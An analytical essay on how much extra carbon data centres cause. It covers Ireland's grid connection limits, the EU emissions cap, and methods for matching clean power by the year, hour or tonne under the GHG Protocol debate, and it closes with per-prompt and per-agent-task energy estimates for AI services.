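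There is little evidence about what happens to refused data centres, and no published study appears to have followed a group of them. The Irish Times' *The data centre dilemma* (2026) reports the worry that a complete halt would signal to international investors that Ireland can't support AI-intensive projects, which implies that some would go abroad. American developers also tend to propose one project in several places at once. Both suggest that developers have alternatives, but neither shows how often they use them or which grids they choose.

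Ireland provides something close to an experiment. In November 2021 the CRU tightened its criteria so much that the effect was a de facto moratorium on new connections, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. Data-centre consumption still rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025, because sites with older agreements were still filling up. Other developers turned to the gas network. By November 2024, Daly reports, 11 data centres had contracts for a gas connection and 22 more had made formal enquiries. One project since approved in Ennis, County Clare, would get two-thirds of its power from gas plants on site.

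A developer who is refused a grid connection may turn to another fuel in the same country. If the developer installs simple gas turbines, which emit more per megawatt-hour than the gas plants on the grid, the refusal raises emissions. This is a better argument for granting grid connections than the risk that developers will move abroad, because at least some Irish developers have sought gas supplies. It is unclear whether they would all have used the gas for continuous power, since many of the connections may be for backup.

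A data centre refused in Ireland might be built in Poland instead. A local council can reasonably consider this, but it doesn't affect an estimate of how much AI as a whole adds to the world's emissions. That estimate compares the world with one that has no AI, where the data centre would be in neither country, so the emissions it would have caused in Poland can't be subtracted.

### Would other customers have used the power?

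A data centre can raise electricity prices by bringing more expensive power plants into use. If other customers respond by buying less, the grid needs less extra generation than the data centre consumes. The same can happen without any change in price when a data centre takes the last spare grid capacity in an area, so a factory can't connect.

The evidence for a large response to prices is weak. Current±'s *Navigating the data centre boom and energy consumption in Ireland* says Britain's electricity demand fell by 3.4% in 2023, mainly because of high prices. But that fall followed the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a far larger shock than any data centre could cause. In Ireland, the average wholesale price rose from €37 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €225 at its 2022 peak. According to CSO figures, customers other than data centres used 2% more electricity in 2022 than in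 2020, then 1.3% less in 2023. These figures can't isolate the effect of price, because the pandemic had lowered business demand in 2020 and household bills follow wholesale prices slowly and only in part. But they make it unlikely that these customers cut their use by anything close to a megawatt-hour for each one that data centres used.

No study appears to have measured how much data centres have discouraged demand from other users. Without such a measurement, subtracting 10% for this effect is a guess, and subtracting 100% is almost certainly wrong.

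Even a real reduction in other users' electricity demand can be bad for the climate. A household that decides against a heat pump because electricity is expensive keeps burning oil or gas. Daly calculates that new heat pumps in Ireland will cause 1.15 million tonnes of emissions from power generation between 2021 and 2030 and avoid 7.97 million tonnes from heating fuel. For electric cars, the figures are 0.86 million and 5.81 million tonnes. If data centres priced out these users, the power sector's emissions would rise by less than expected, but the country's total would rise by more than expected.

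### What a legal cap changes

The European Union caps emissions from power stations, heavy industry and some transport through its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS). The system covers roughly 35–40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026). Each emitter must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year. When a gas plant runs more to supply a data centre, its owner has to buy more allowances. That raises their price until another emitter finds it cheaper to cut its own emissions, so the total stays at the cap.

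This happens only if the cap binds. *Identifying Operation Equilibrium in Integrated Electricity, Natural Gas, and Carbon-Emission Markets* (2022) models a small energy system with a cap of 225 tons. The carbon price stays at zero until electricity demand has grown by 30%, when emissions reach the cap. Until then, other emitters have no reason to cut back when demand grows, so emissions from new demand add to the total.

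The EU's cap limits emissions less strictly than a fixed cap would, because the supply of allowances responds to demand for them. When more than 833 million allowances are in circulation, the EU moves some into a Market Stability Reserve, and when fewer than 400 million are, it releases some from the reserve. It permanently cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. When a data centre uses up part of the surplus, fewer allowances therefore enter the reserve and the EU cancels fewer.

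Suppose the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus each year and other emitters put off their cuts. The example data centre's gas use shrinks the surplus by 280,320 allowances. The reserve then takes in about 67,000 fewer allowances the next year, and if the EU would have cancelled those, another 67,000 tonnes of emissions become legal. The effect continues for as long as the surplus stays smaller. If other emitters cut at once, the surplus doesn't change, so the reserve takes in as many allowances as it would have without the data centre.

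The European Commission has proposed to end the cancellations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. The reserve would then only delay the use of allowances. If it eventually released them all, a data centre's effect on the total would return to zero.

Legislators can also change the cap itself. At the present rate of decline, it would reach zero around 2040, according to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission proposed a slower decline, with yearly reductions of 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036 in place of 4.4%. One analyst quoted in OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* expects installations could emit for nearly a decade longer than under current rules. The article's headline mentions pressure from industry, but nothing in the article shows that data centres were behind the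 change. Still, a data centre that opens today may run into the 2040s. If heavy demand for power makes a strict cap politically harder to keep, some of the data centre's emissions will be additional.

The cap argument is therefore strong for a European data centre over the next few years but weak over its whole life. It fails wherever no binding cap applies, including in much of the United States.

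Ireland's national carbon budgets are legally binding, like the EU cap, but they have no tradable permits, so when data centres use more of the budget, nothing forces another sector to use less. Bonserio and Daly write that the overshoot would require "impossible compensatory cuts" from transport, heating and industry. The Climate Change Advisory Council says that neither law nor policy makes clear what happens when the electricity sector exceeds its ceiling. An Irish data centre can therefore push the country further past its own limits while adding little to Europe's total emissions.

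### Forecasts and targets

Two kinds of baseline are easy to confuse. A forecast baseline describes what would probably happen without the data centre, so comparing emissions against it shows how much the data centre added. A target baseline describes what ought to happen under a climate law or plan. Comparing emissions against it shows whether a country is within its commitments, but not what caused any excess.

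A country can exceed its carbon budget by far more than its data centres add. IIEA's *Data Centre’s in Ireland* reports that Ireland's carbon budget for 2026 to 2030 is 200 million tonnes, and that official projections exceed it by 77 to 114 million. Most of the excess has nothing to do with data centres. Suppose a group of data centres raises projected emissions from 290 million to 295 million tonnes, leaving the country 95 million over budget. A critic who blames them for all 95 million is including emissions from other sources, such as cars and cattle. But a defender who calls the added 5 million trivial beside 290 million overlooks that the country would have exceeded its budget even without them.

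In the electricity sector the gap is much narrower, with a projected overshoot of 2.5 million tonnes by 2030. The example data centre would add 1.4 million tonnes over five years, more than half of that amount, but any other group of customers with equal added emissions could be held equally responsible. The overshoot has no single cause, and which user appears responsible depends on which one the analyst adds last.

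Estimates are also misleading when they treat targets as forecasts. Ireland aims for 80% renewable electricity by 2030. If an analyst assumes that Ireland will meet this target with the new data centre connected, and counts gas for only the remaining fifth of the data centre's supply, the estimate is 56,064 tonnes a year. But Ireland reached 41% in 2025 against a target of 50%, so the assumption leaves out most of the gas that the data centre would probably use.

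People can also choose a forecast that suits their argument. Someone who expects coal plants to stay open anyway can present a gas-powered data centre as an improvement on the grid around it, while someone who expects every planned wind farm to open on time can say that each megawatt-hour the data centre uses delays the end of fossil fuel. There is evidence to support both. According to the Energy Transitions Commission, an international group of companies and research bodies, data centres in the United States account for half of all new clean-energy contracts and also for the largest increase in new fossil-fuel capacity, so quoting only half of the finding is enough to suggest a baseline.

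### Limiting the choice

An analyst needs a baseline but can choose it before seeing the result. The GHG Protocol received 185 responses to its consultation on consequential accounting for electricity, and its July 2026 summary lists several proposals that would help. They mostly concern clean-energy projects, but the reasoning also applies to data centres.

Several respondents wanted to fix the baseline once, at the start of a project, and still report results every year. They worried that a project which cleans up the grid also lowers the emissions in a baseline recalculated annually, so its benefit seems to shrink. For a data centre, annual recalculation understates the added emissions instead. If a utility builds a gas plant to serve the data centre, and next year's baseline treats that plant as part of the existing grid, some of the emissions the data centre caused are no longer counted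 as its own.

A fixed forecast can go out of date, however. The CRU cites a grid operator's projection of 9.4 TWh of data-centre demand for 2025, while the CSO measured 7.7 TWh. Different definitions may explain some of that gap, but demand forecasts are often wrong. It is safer to fix the method in advance, including which plants count as responding and what is assumed to happen to a refused project, then replace the forecasts with measured fuel use and demand as the data arrive. A few respondents suggested something similar, with a whole-life estimate at the outset and yearly figures once the project is running.

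Publishing several baselines also helps, if each comes with its evidence. For the example data centre in Ireland, the main figure would be 280,320 tonnes a year, because gas plants there usually meet added demand. The relocation figure would appear beside it only with a named destination and some estimate of *p*. The figure under the EU cap would also appear, with a note that the rules may change. A bare range from −210,240 to +630,720 would be worse than a single number, because it would give a coal plant that Ireland no longer has the same weight as the gas plants it runs every day.

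Many respondents asked companies to count the emissions their electricity use causes as well as those their projects avoid. Both counts need the same baseline. If a company argues that its European data centre adds no emissions because of the cap, it can't also claim that its European wind farm prevents emissions, since under a binding cap the wind farm only frees allowances for somebody else.

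## Do clean-energy purchases cancel the emissions a data centre adds?

Clean-energy purchases can cancel the emissions a data centre adds, but most so far have probably cancelled only part of them. A purchase cancels emissions if it leads to clean generation that would not otherwise exist, and if that generation makes fossil-fuel plants burn less. A company can buy as much clean electricity as its data centre uses in a year without achieving either. In grid models, buying new, local clean power to match consumption in every hour cancels much more of the emissions, though it costs more.

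### Certificates and long-term contracts

The owner of a wind farm can sell both its electricity and a certificate for each megawatt-hour that records where it came from. A company that buys certificates can count the same number of megawatt-hours of its electricity use as clean under the market-based method. It then retires the certificates so that nobody else can use them. Companies can also buy certificates without the electricity, often from plants that have run for years. These "unbundled" certificates bring the owners a little extra income but rarely change how much they generate. Xu, Ricks and colleagues, in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), cite several earlier studies which found that unbundled certificates led to little if any additional clean power.

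A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a contract to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, often for 10 to 15 years. In a *virtual* PPA, no electricity passes from the plant to the buyer. If a wind farm's agreed price is $40 per megawatt-hour, the buyer adds $10 when the market pays $30, and the wind farm hands over $10 when the market pays $50. The wind farm always earns $40, and the buyer gets the certificates. The data centre still draws power from its local grid, which may be a thousand kilometres from the wind farm.

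According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, power purchase agreements (PPAs) have played an important part in speeding up clean-energy construction. A PPA signed before construction is better evidence of an effect than a certificate bought afterwards, because a steady income helps a developer get a loan. In 2021, large American buyers contracted for 11 GW of new renewable capacity, about a third of what the country added that year, but this figure doesn't show how much of that capacity developers would have built anyway.

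### Would the project have happened anyway?

*Additionality* is the condition that a clean-energy project would not have happened without the buyer. The GHG Protocol's consultation paper on consequential methods describes nine tests for it. Three come up most often in practice:

- The legal test excludes projects that a law or regulation already requires.
- The timing test excludes projects that the developer had already planned or started before the buyer's money was on offer.
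- The financial test excludes projects that would have been profitable enough without the buyer. If investors want an 8% return and a solar farm would earn 9% from selling electricity alone, it fails. If it would earn 7% and the contract raises that to 8%, it passes.

The financial test comes closest to showing what would have happened without the purchase, but it is the hardest to check because developers keep their finances confidential. Of those who answered the GHG Protocol's questions on each test, 64% would make the legal test mandatory and 49% the timing test, but only 17% the financial test. Existing programmes make similar choices. RE100, a group of companies committed to renewable electricity, requires a timing test but not a legal or financial one.

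Every test rejects some projects that needed a buyer and accepts some that didn't, and a stricter test makes more of the first mistake and fewer of the second. Some respondents therefore wanted the burden of proof to depend on the claim. A company that says it supports renewable energy would only have to pass an easy test, while one that says its contract avoided 50,000 tonnes of emissions would have to show, for example, that it provided 70–80% of the project's financing.

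Even a project that passes all three tests may add no clean power. Suppose two developers each want to build a solar farm, and the local grid has room for only one. A data-centre company signs a PPA with the first developer, who could not have built without it. The second developer, who needed no contract, loses the grid connection and gives up. The first project passes every test, yet the region has as much solar power as it would have had without the PPA. Finding out how often this happens requires a model of the whole grid.

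### By the year, by the hour or by the tonne

Companies match clean power to their consumption in three ways. *Annual matching* compares the megawatt-hours of clean power bought with the megawatt-hours used over the year, wherever and whenever the plants generate. *Hourly matching* counts clean power only if it is generated in the same hour the buyer uses electricity, usually on the same regional grid. *Emissions matching* compares the tonnes of emissions that consumption adds with the tonnes that the purchased power avoids, using marginal emission rates for both.

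The example data centre from earlier sections draws a steady 80 MW, or 1,920 MWh a day. Its owner buys the output of a new solar farm that also generates 1,920 MWh a day, producing 160 MW for twelve hours and nothing for the other twelve. The region already has a lot of solar power, some of which goes to waste, so the marginal emission rate is only 0.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour by day. At night, gas plants respond to changes in demand, and the rate is 0.4 tonnes.

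| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's use (MWh) | 960 | 960 | 1,920 |
| Solar generation (MWh) | 1,920 | 0 | 1,920 |
| Marginal rate (tonnes per MWh) | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Emissions from the data centre's use (tonnes) | 96 | 384 | 480 |
| Emissions the solar farm avoids (tonnes) | 192 | 0 | 192 |
| Net added emissions (tonnes) | −96 | +384 | +288 |

Under annual matching, the data centre counts as 100% clean. Under hourly matching it is 50% clean, because the solar farm covers its use by day and none of it at night. Under emissions matching, the purchase cancels 40% of the emissions the data centre causes. If the solar farm would not have been built without the purchase, the data centre and solar farm together add about 105,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If someone would have built it anyway, the added emissions are about 175,000 tonnes.

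To match every hour, the owner could add batteries. If they lose 15% of the energy they take in, the solar farm needs a daytime output of about 174 MW, and the batteries have to deliver 960 MWh each night. Matching emissions can be cheaper. The same solar farm would have to be two and a half times as big, but the owner could instead buy 600 MWh a day, less than a third of what the data centre uses, from a new wind farm in a coal region where the marginal rate is 0.8.

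Clean capacity that matches a data centre's load can also fail to cancel its emissions because of where it is built. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) describes a small grid on which a data centre adds 5 MW of load and its owner adds 5 MW of clean capacity, but the transmission line between them is already full. A fossil-fuel plant elsewhere has to supply the data centre, and the clean plants generate less than before, as in the triangle of towns described earlier. Each extra megawatt-hour the data centre uses adds 1.8 tons of CO2, however much clean capacity is on the other side of the line.

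### What grid models find

Xu and colleagues were the first to compare all three strategies in a model that also calculates which plants get built. They simulated the western United States in 2030, with customers who made up 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand in one region (either California or Wyoming and Colorado combined) buying new, local clean power. They compared each run with one without the purchases, and also ran a version without the buyers' demand. If purchases lower emissions by as much as removing the demand would, they cancel the emissions that the demand adds.

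Removing the demand lowered emissions by about 0.25 tonnes per megawatt-hour in California and by more than 0.4 in Wyoming and Colorado. Annual matching barely lowered them. Buyers chose the cheapest clean power, which was solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. Their plants pushed down prices in sunny or windy hours, so independent developers built fewer plants of the same kind, and gas and coal plants ran about as much as before.

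Emissions matching did no better. Fossil-fuel plants were on the operating margin in most hours, so each new solar farm got credit under the short-run rates for displacing gas, even though in the model it displaced another solar farm.

Hourly matching did lower emissions, because buyers had to pay for clean power in hours when nobody would otherwise have supplied it. In California, matching 100% of hours cut emissions by more than removing the demand would have, because buyers had to build more than they needed and sold the surplus. In Wyoming and Colorado, the cut fell to about 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour when advanced technologies were available, so at worst hourly matching cancelled about half of the emissions the demand added. Other customers there used more fossil power because the buyers had taken some of the best sites.

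An hourly rule without a limit on surplus sales can produce results closer to those of annual matching. When Xu and colleagues let 10% of customers in Wyoming and Colorado sell unlimited surplus power, those customers bought more than five times the power they used, nearly all of it wind. This displaced other wind farms and almost eliminated the benefit.

| Strategy | Effect on emissions in the central cases | Extra cost to buyers in California ($ per MWh) |
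|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | None or almost none | 0–4 |
| Emissions matching | None or almost none | 0–6 |
| Hourly matching, 84–100% of use | A substantial cut | 8–27 |

At $27 per megawatt-hour, the example data centre would pay about $19 million a year more for its electricity.

### How far to trust the models

The near-zero result for annual matching depends on a surplus of certificates. State laws in the West require utilities to hold certificates for a share of their sales. ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), a webinar Q&A, reports that these laws required certificates for about 34% of western demand, while qualifying plants supplied 43%. A company could therefore retire some of the surplus and still leave utilities with enough certificates to comply.

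The outcome changes when the law requires more clean power than the market would build. Xu and colleagues added a rule that 80% of western electricity must be clean, up from 74% without the rule. When a company retired certificates, utilities then had to find others, which required building more clean plants. Under this rule, annual matching did lower emissions, at $10–40 per ton, compared with $20–100 for hourly matching. In California, it cut them by more than removing the demand would have. NYU's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* reports a similar result for hydrogen production, which also needs large amounts of new electricity. On grids with strong renewable mandates, annual matching did nearly as well as hourly matching, at a much lower cost.

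Subsidies matter for the same reason. Xu and colleagues assumed the full tax credits of 2022, which made many solar and wind farms profitable without a corporate buyer. Those credits have since been cut back, so more projects may need a buyer. If they do, annual purchases reduce emissions more than the 2023 results imply.

In later modelling, EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* finds that annual matching achieves 13–38% of the emissions reductions that hourly matching does. *System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2025) also finds that hourly matching with new and local plants could cut emissions most, but its range of costs is wider than in earlier work, at $11–63 per megawatt-hour for the country and $1–130 across its regions. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement*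 (Riepin and Brown, 2024) likewise concludes that hourly matching lowers emissions, in several locations and as grids get cleaner. A grant from Google supported Riepin's work.

Much of the disagreement about annual matching stems from how studies treat additionality. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) reviews the hydrogen studies and notes that their results for annual matching depend heavily on how each team modelled it. Annual matching does badly in models where a purchased wind farm can replace one that developers would have built anyway, and well in models where purchased plants are added to all the others. Under either assumption, hourly matching kept emissions below those of ordinary hydrogen made from natural gas.

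Real markets probably lie somewhere between. EPA (2025), the US environmental regulator, says models of this kind underlie the claim that whole classes of voluntary purchases have no effect, and warns that the models have important limitations. One limitation is that the model used by Xu and colleagues assumes every plant that lowers the total cost of electricity gets built, whereas a real developer may need a long contract before a bank will lend. Where finance is the obstacle, no rival would build the same solar farm, so the buyer adds one. The buyer may add very little where the obstacle is a planning queue or a full grid, as in Ireland.

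### A contract with an existing nuclear plant

A data centre's owner can buy power from a nuclear plant that already runs day and night and satisfy every kind of matching without reducing the emissions the data centre adds. Suppose the owner of the example data centre contracts with such a plant for all 700,800 MWh the data centre uses each year. The plant generates no more than it did before, so gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supply the extra demand. The grid emits 280,320 tonnes more a year, although the company reports zero emissions under the market-based method.

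The households and factories that used to share the nuclear power now get more of their electricity from gas. Consistent accounts would show their emissions rising by as much as the data centre's fall. In practice, many of them use a grid average that still includes the nuclear plant, so they and the data centre both count the same clean power. Better accounting would remove the double count, but it wouldn't stop the gas plants from running. Building the data centre next to the reactor and connecting it by its own cable doesn't help either, because that power would otherwise have gone to the grid.

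Hourly matching doesn't exclude this case, because the plant is local and generates in every hour. Xu and colleagues avoided it by allowing only new plants in their model. According to WattTime (2025), even very high levels of hourly matching bring little benefit if existing clean plants count towards the match. WattTime opposes mandatory local hourly matching and sells data for the alternative, but Xu and colleagues agree that buying power that would have been generated anyway has no effect on emissions.

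The exception is a plant that would have closed. If the contract keeps it open, its output is additional from the day it would have shut, and 700,800 MWh of that output would cancel the data centre's emissions in the example. If the plant would have stayed profitable for another ten years, the contract avoids no emissions in that time. If closure is only possible, the purchase deserves partial credit. With a 25% chance of closure, the expected saving is 70,080 tonnes a year, and the data centre still adds about 210,000. A contract that reopens a closed reactor, such as Microsoft's for Three Mile Island, has a much better case than one for a reactor that was never in danger of closing.

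### The dispute over the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The GHG Protocol's current rules for purchased electricity date from 2015. They ask companies to match certificates "as close as possible" to the time of consumption, which in practice lets them match by the year. In October 2025 the organisation proposed requiring large companies to match by the hour, using clean power from places that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies would be exempt, and a "legacy clause" could let existing contracts count under the old rules. For electricity not covered by any contract, companies would have to use an emission rate that excludes clean power claimed by others or, if no such rate is available, a fossil-fuel rate. That would deal with the double counting of nuclear plants, but the proposal did not require clean power to come from new plants.

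The GHG Protocol's Scope 2 consultation had received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries by the end of January 2026. Of the 909 respondents who rated the hourly requirement, 22% supported it and 70% gave it low or no support, according to the *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026). Companies, the largest group, were among the most opposed, with 12% in favour. Academics and campaign groups split almost evenly. Among providers of emissions data and software, who would sell the tools for hourly accounting, 81% supported it. The legacy clause had 90% support.

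These percentages describe who took part and don't show which rule would work best. The organisation had said in advance that the consultation was not a vote.

Google is the best-known supporter of hourly matching. It has adopted the goal for its own electricity, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how it is expanding the use of certificates that record the hour of generation. EnergyTag, a non-profit that writes standards for such certificates, lists Google and Microsoft among those it works with. BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026) reports that a wider group of companies joined a campaign for round-the-clock clean power in June 2026. Supporters' simplest argument is that no company should be able to claim it runs on solar power at midnight. They also say that hourly rules would create demand for batteries, geothermal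 plants and other sources that can supply electricity when wind and sunshine are scarce. In modelling that supports this claim, Xu and colleagues found that buyers turned to long-duration storage and other advanced technologies only when they had to match by the hour.

Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors have backed emissions matching through the Emissions First Partnership. The group argues that companies should spend each dollar where it avoids the most CO2, which may be on a coal-heavy grid far from any data centre. WattTime adds that this would direct money to poorer countries that have attracted little investment in renewables. Among opponents of the hourly proposal in the consultation, 87% feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power at all, and 84% wanted it to be optional.

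Xu and colleagues did not test the strongest part of the Emissions First case. To keep the three strategies comparable, they required all buyers to purchase locally, so their near-zero result applies only to emissions matching within one region. A company that builds a solar farm on a distant coal-heavy grid might reduce emissions much more. The company would still have to show that local developers weren't about to build the same farm, and a high short-run marginal emissions rate is not evidence of that.

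If annual matching achieves 13–38% of the emissions reductions of hourly matching, as in EPRI's results, an hourly rule would still cut emissions more than an annual one unless it drove away more than 62–87% of purchases. Few respondents seem to have predicted a loss that large. But EPRI's comparison doesn't fully apply to the October proposal, because a company could have met the proposed rule partly with power from old dams and reactors. A few respondents made the same objection. They cited research on "three pillars", which requires clean power to be hourly, deliverable and new, and noted that the proposal left out the third.

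In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board decided not to proceed with the proposal as it stood. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the board called for work on several market-based approaches that "reflect different theories of change", and asked its technical working group to refine them. One theory is that easy rules attract more buyers and so lead to more clean power, while the other is that purchases make a difference only under strict rules. Tim Mohin, the organisation's chief executive, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". That is hard to reconcile with 22% support for hourly matching, unless many of those who rejected it wanted a different kind of rigour.

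GHG Protocol appears not to have chosen between the approaches by early December 2026. It is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, and the two plan to publish a joint draft for comment in the second quarter of 2027, Trellis reports. The software company Terrascope says the final version is due at the end of 2028, a year later than GHG Protocol had planned in 2025. Until then the 2015 rules apply, and a data-centre company can keep reporting annual matches.

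The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, may expose this gap sooner. It has made hourly matching optional for now, but it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). The data centre with the solar farm would then have to publish its 50% hourly match as well as its 100% figure.

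### Induced minus avoided

The GHG Protocol's separate consultation on consequential accounting bears more directly on what a data centre adds. The consultation paper proposed this formula:

emissions impact = sum over all hours of (clean electricity purchased × marginal emission rate)

For the data centre with the solar farm, this gives 192 tonnes avoided a day, or about 70,000 tonnes a year. This figure excludes the 480 tonnes a day that the data centre's own consumption causes. A company could therefore double its electricity use and report the same impact. It could also buy a little more clean power each year and report a growing impact while total emissions rose.

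Of the 133 respondents who gave an opinion, 84, or 63%, called the formula inappropriate. The GHG Protocol says that many of them objected to the burden of collecting hourly data for unclear benefits. Others called the formula one-sided, though the organisation doesn't say how many. They pointed out that the experts who drafted it had originally proposed to count the emissions "induced" by consumption as well, and to subtract one from the other. That version can be written as:

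net added emissions = sum over all hours of (electricity consumed × marginal rate where consumed) − sum over all hours of (additional clean generation × marginal rate where generated)

In the example, this gives 480 − 192 = 288 tonnes a day, as in the table. If the solar farm would have existed anyway, the second sum is zero and the result is 480 tonnes. If there is a 50% chance that it would have existed, the expected result is 384 tonnes.

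Data-centre companies would lose most from a switch to the net formula. The one-sided formula counts each of their contracts in their favour, while the net formula shows whether the contracts keep up with their growth. But the net formula would give them credit for moving work to cleaner hours, which the one-sided formula ignores. In the example, shifting 100 MWh from night to day avoids 30 tonnes of emissions. The net formula would also reward clean plants on distant coal-heavy grids, which the October proposal on hourly matching would have excluded.

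The net formula gives battery owners a smaller but more accurate benefit. A battery that takes in 1.18 MWh by day and returns 1 MWh at night avoids 0.4 tonnes at night, but charging it adds about 0.12 tonnes, so the net saving is 0.28 tonnes. Some respondents warned that the one-sided version could overstate the effect of storage in this way.

Critics of AI's energy use might object to how companies use the net figure, even though it measures what they asked about. The owner of the example data centre could bring its net figure to zero by buying the 600 MWh a day of wind power in a coal region, while gas plants near the data centre burned as much as before. If the wind farm is additional and each MWh avoids 0.8 tonnes of emissions, the global climate is no worse off, but the people who live beside the gas plants are. If the rate is actually 0.4 because gas has replaced coal on the margin,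 the purchase avoids only 240 tonnes a day, and half of the data centre's emissions remain. If companies published the induced and avoided emissions as well as the difference, readers could at least see how much the net figure depends on the estimated rate.

Hourly matching has an advantage here that its supporters seldom mention. If a company adds new clean generation in the same place and hour as its consumption, the two sides of the formula cancel whatever the marginal rate is, so nobody has to know which plant would have responded. Emissions matching needs two marginal rates, and nobody can measure either one directly.

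The net formula can also be abused if a company applies different kinds of rate to its data centre's consumption and its clean energy. Suppose it multiplies the data centre's 700,800 MWh by a build-margin rate of 0.2, arguing that the load is permanent, but multiplies the same amount of wind power by an operating-margin rate of 0.4. It would report a net reduction of about 140,000 tonnes a year, even though the wind farm and the data centre will both run for decades. Using either rate for both would give a net change of zero.

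## What does one more prompt add?

An ordinary text question to a chatbot probably adds between 0.1 and 0.3 grams of CO2, about what a petrol car emits driving one metre. A task given to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, adds several hundred times as much. These figures are based on averages, which are a good estimate of what one more prompt adds only where companies add computers in proportion to use.

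### What Google and Mistral count

The best measurement of ordinary chatbot use comes from Google. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues metered the machines that run Gemini, the company's AI assistant, and divided the energy among the prompts the machines answered. They estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them for 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand for 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads for 0.02 Wh. The total excludes training, users' own devices and the network outside Google's data centres. According to Kogod School of Business, outside experts have criticised the paper for its omissions.

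Elsworth and colleagues report emissions of 0.03 grams per prompt, about a third of it from making the hardware. They use Google's 2024 market-based rate of 0.094 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That year's location-based rate of 0.345 would raise the total to about 0.09 grams. At American marginal rates of 0.4 to 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour (equivalently, grams per watt-hour), the electricity alone for the median prompt adds 0.10 to 0.14 grams.

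Google calculated its "median" in an unusual way. It worked out the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for whichever model answered the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few long prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, which makes the mean a poor description of typical use. But a median can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to get a total. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 89 use 0.24 Wh, ten use 4.7 Wh and one uses 150 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 2.2 Wh, nine times higher.

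In 2025, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model with the French environmental agency and a consultancy. Elsworth and colleagues report that, in this assessment, a 400-token answer causes 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent, 38 times Google's figure. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The assessment covers both making and using the hardware, but the per-answer figure excludes training. Mistral doesn't say how much energy an answer takes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the emission rate.

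### Reasoning, video and agents

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses per task and adjusts them all to include the whole server, cooling and other overheads, but exclude idle machines, training and manufacturing. After adjustment, five estimates for ordinary chatbot answers, made with different methods, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, which is good agreement for this field. Estimates for other kinds of use are much less certain.

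| Use | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | CO2 at 0.4 grams per Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 0.14 g |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 0.5 g |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 1.9 g |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 50 g |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 60 g |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 860 g |

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's 4.7 Wh come from a single modelling study, but direct measurements are of the same order of magnitude. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer to competition mathematics problems, counting only the energy used by the chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) attributes the extra energy used in extended reasoning to longer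 outputs. Models wrote 21–75% more tokens per problem with extended reasoning switched on, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

The highest and lowest video estimates differ by a factor of 220. The lowest is for a model running on one chip, and the highest is for a newer version of the CogVideoX model. glia.ca warns of about 680 kWh per hour of generated video, which is the 944 Wh estimate for a five-second clip scaled up to an hour. This is a worst case, and no company has published a measurement for its own commercial video system.

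For agents, the evidence comes mostly from two people who analysed their own logs. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into the coding agent Claude Code over eight weeks, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Those prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, because an agent calls the model again after it reads a file or runs a command. Each call also reprocesses the whole conversation so far, which accounted for 96% of the 3.2 billion tokens. Hausfather estimates that the prompts used 170 kWh in total, or 150 Wh each. The true figure could be half or double that, mainly because no AI company discloses how much energy the reprocessing takes.

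Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimates 41 Wh for a median session and about 1,300 Wh for a working day with two or three agents running at once. He started from an outside estimate for a long ChatGPT query and assumed that energy per token follows Anthropic's prices, an assumption he calls "pretty silly". The two analyses share some of these conversion factors, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

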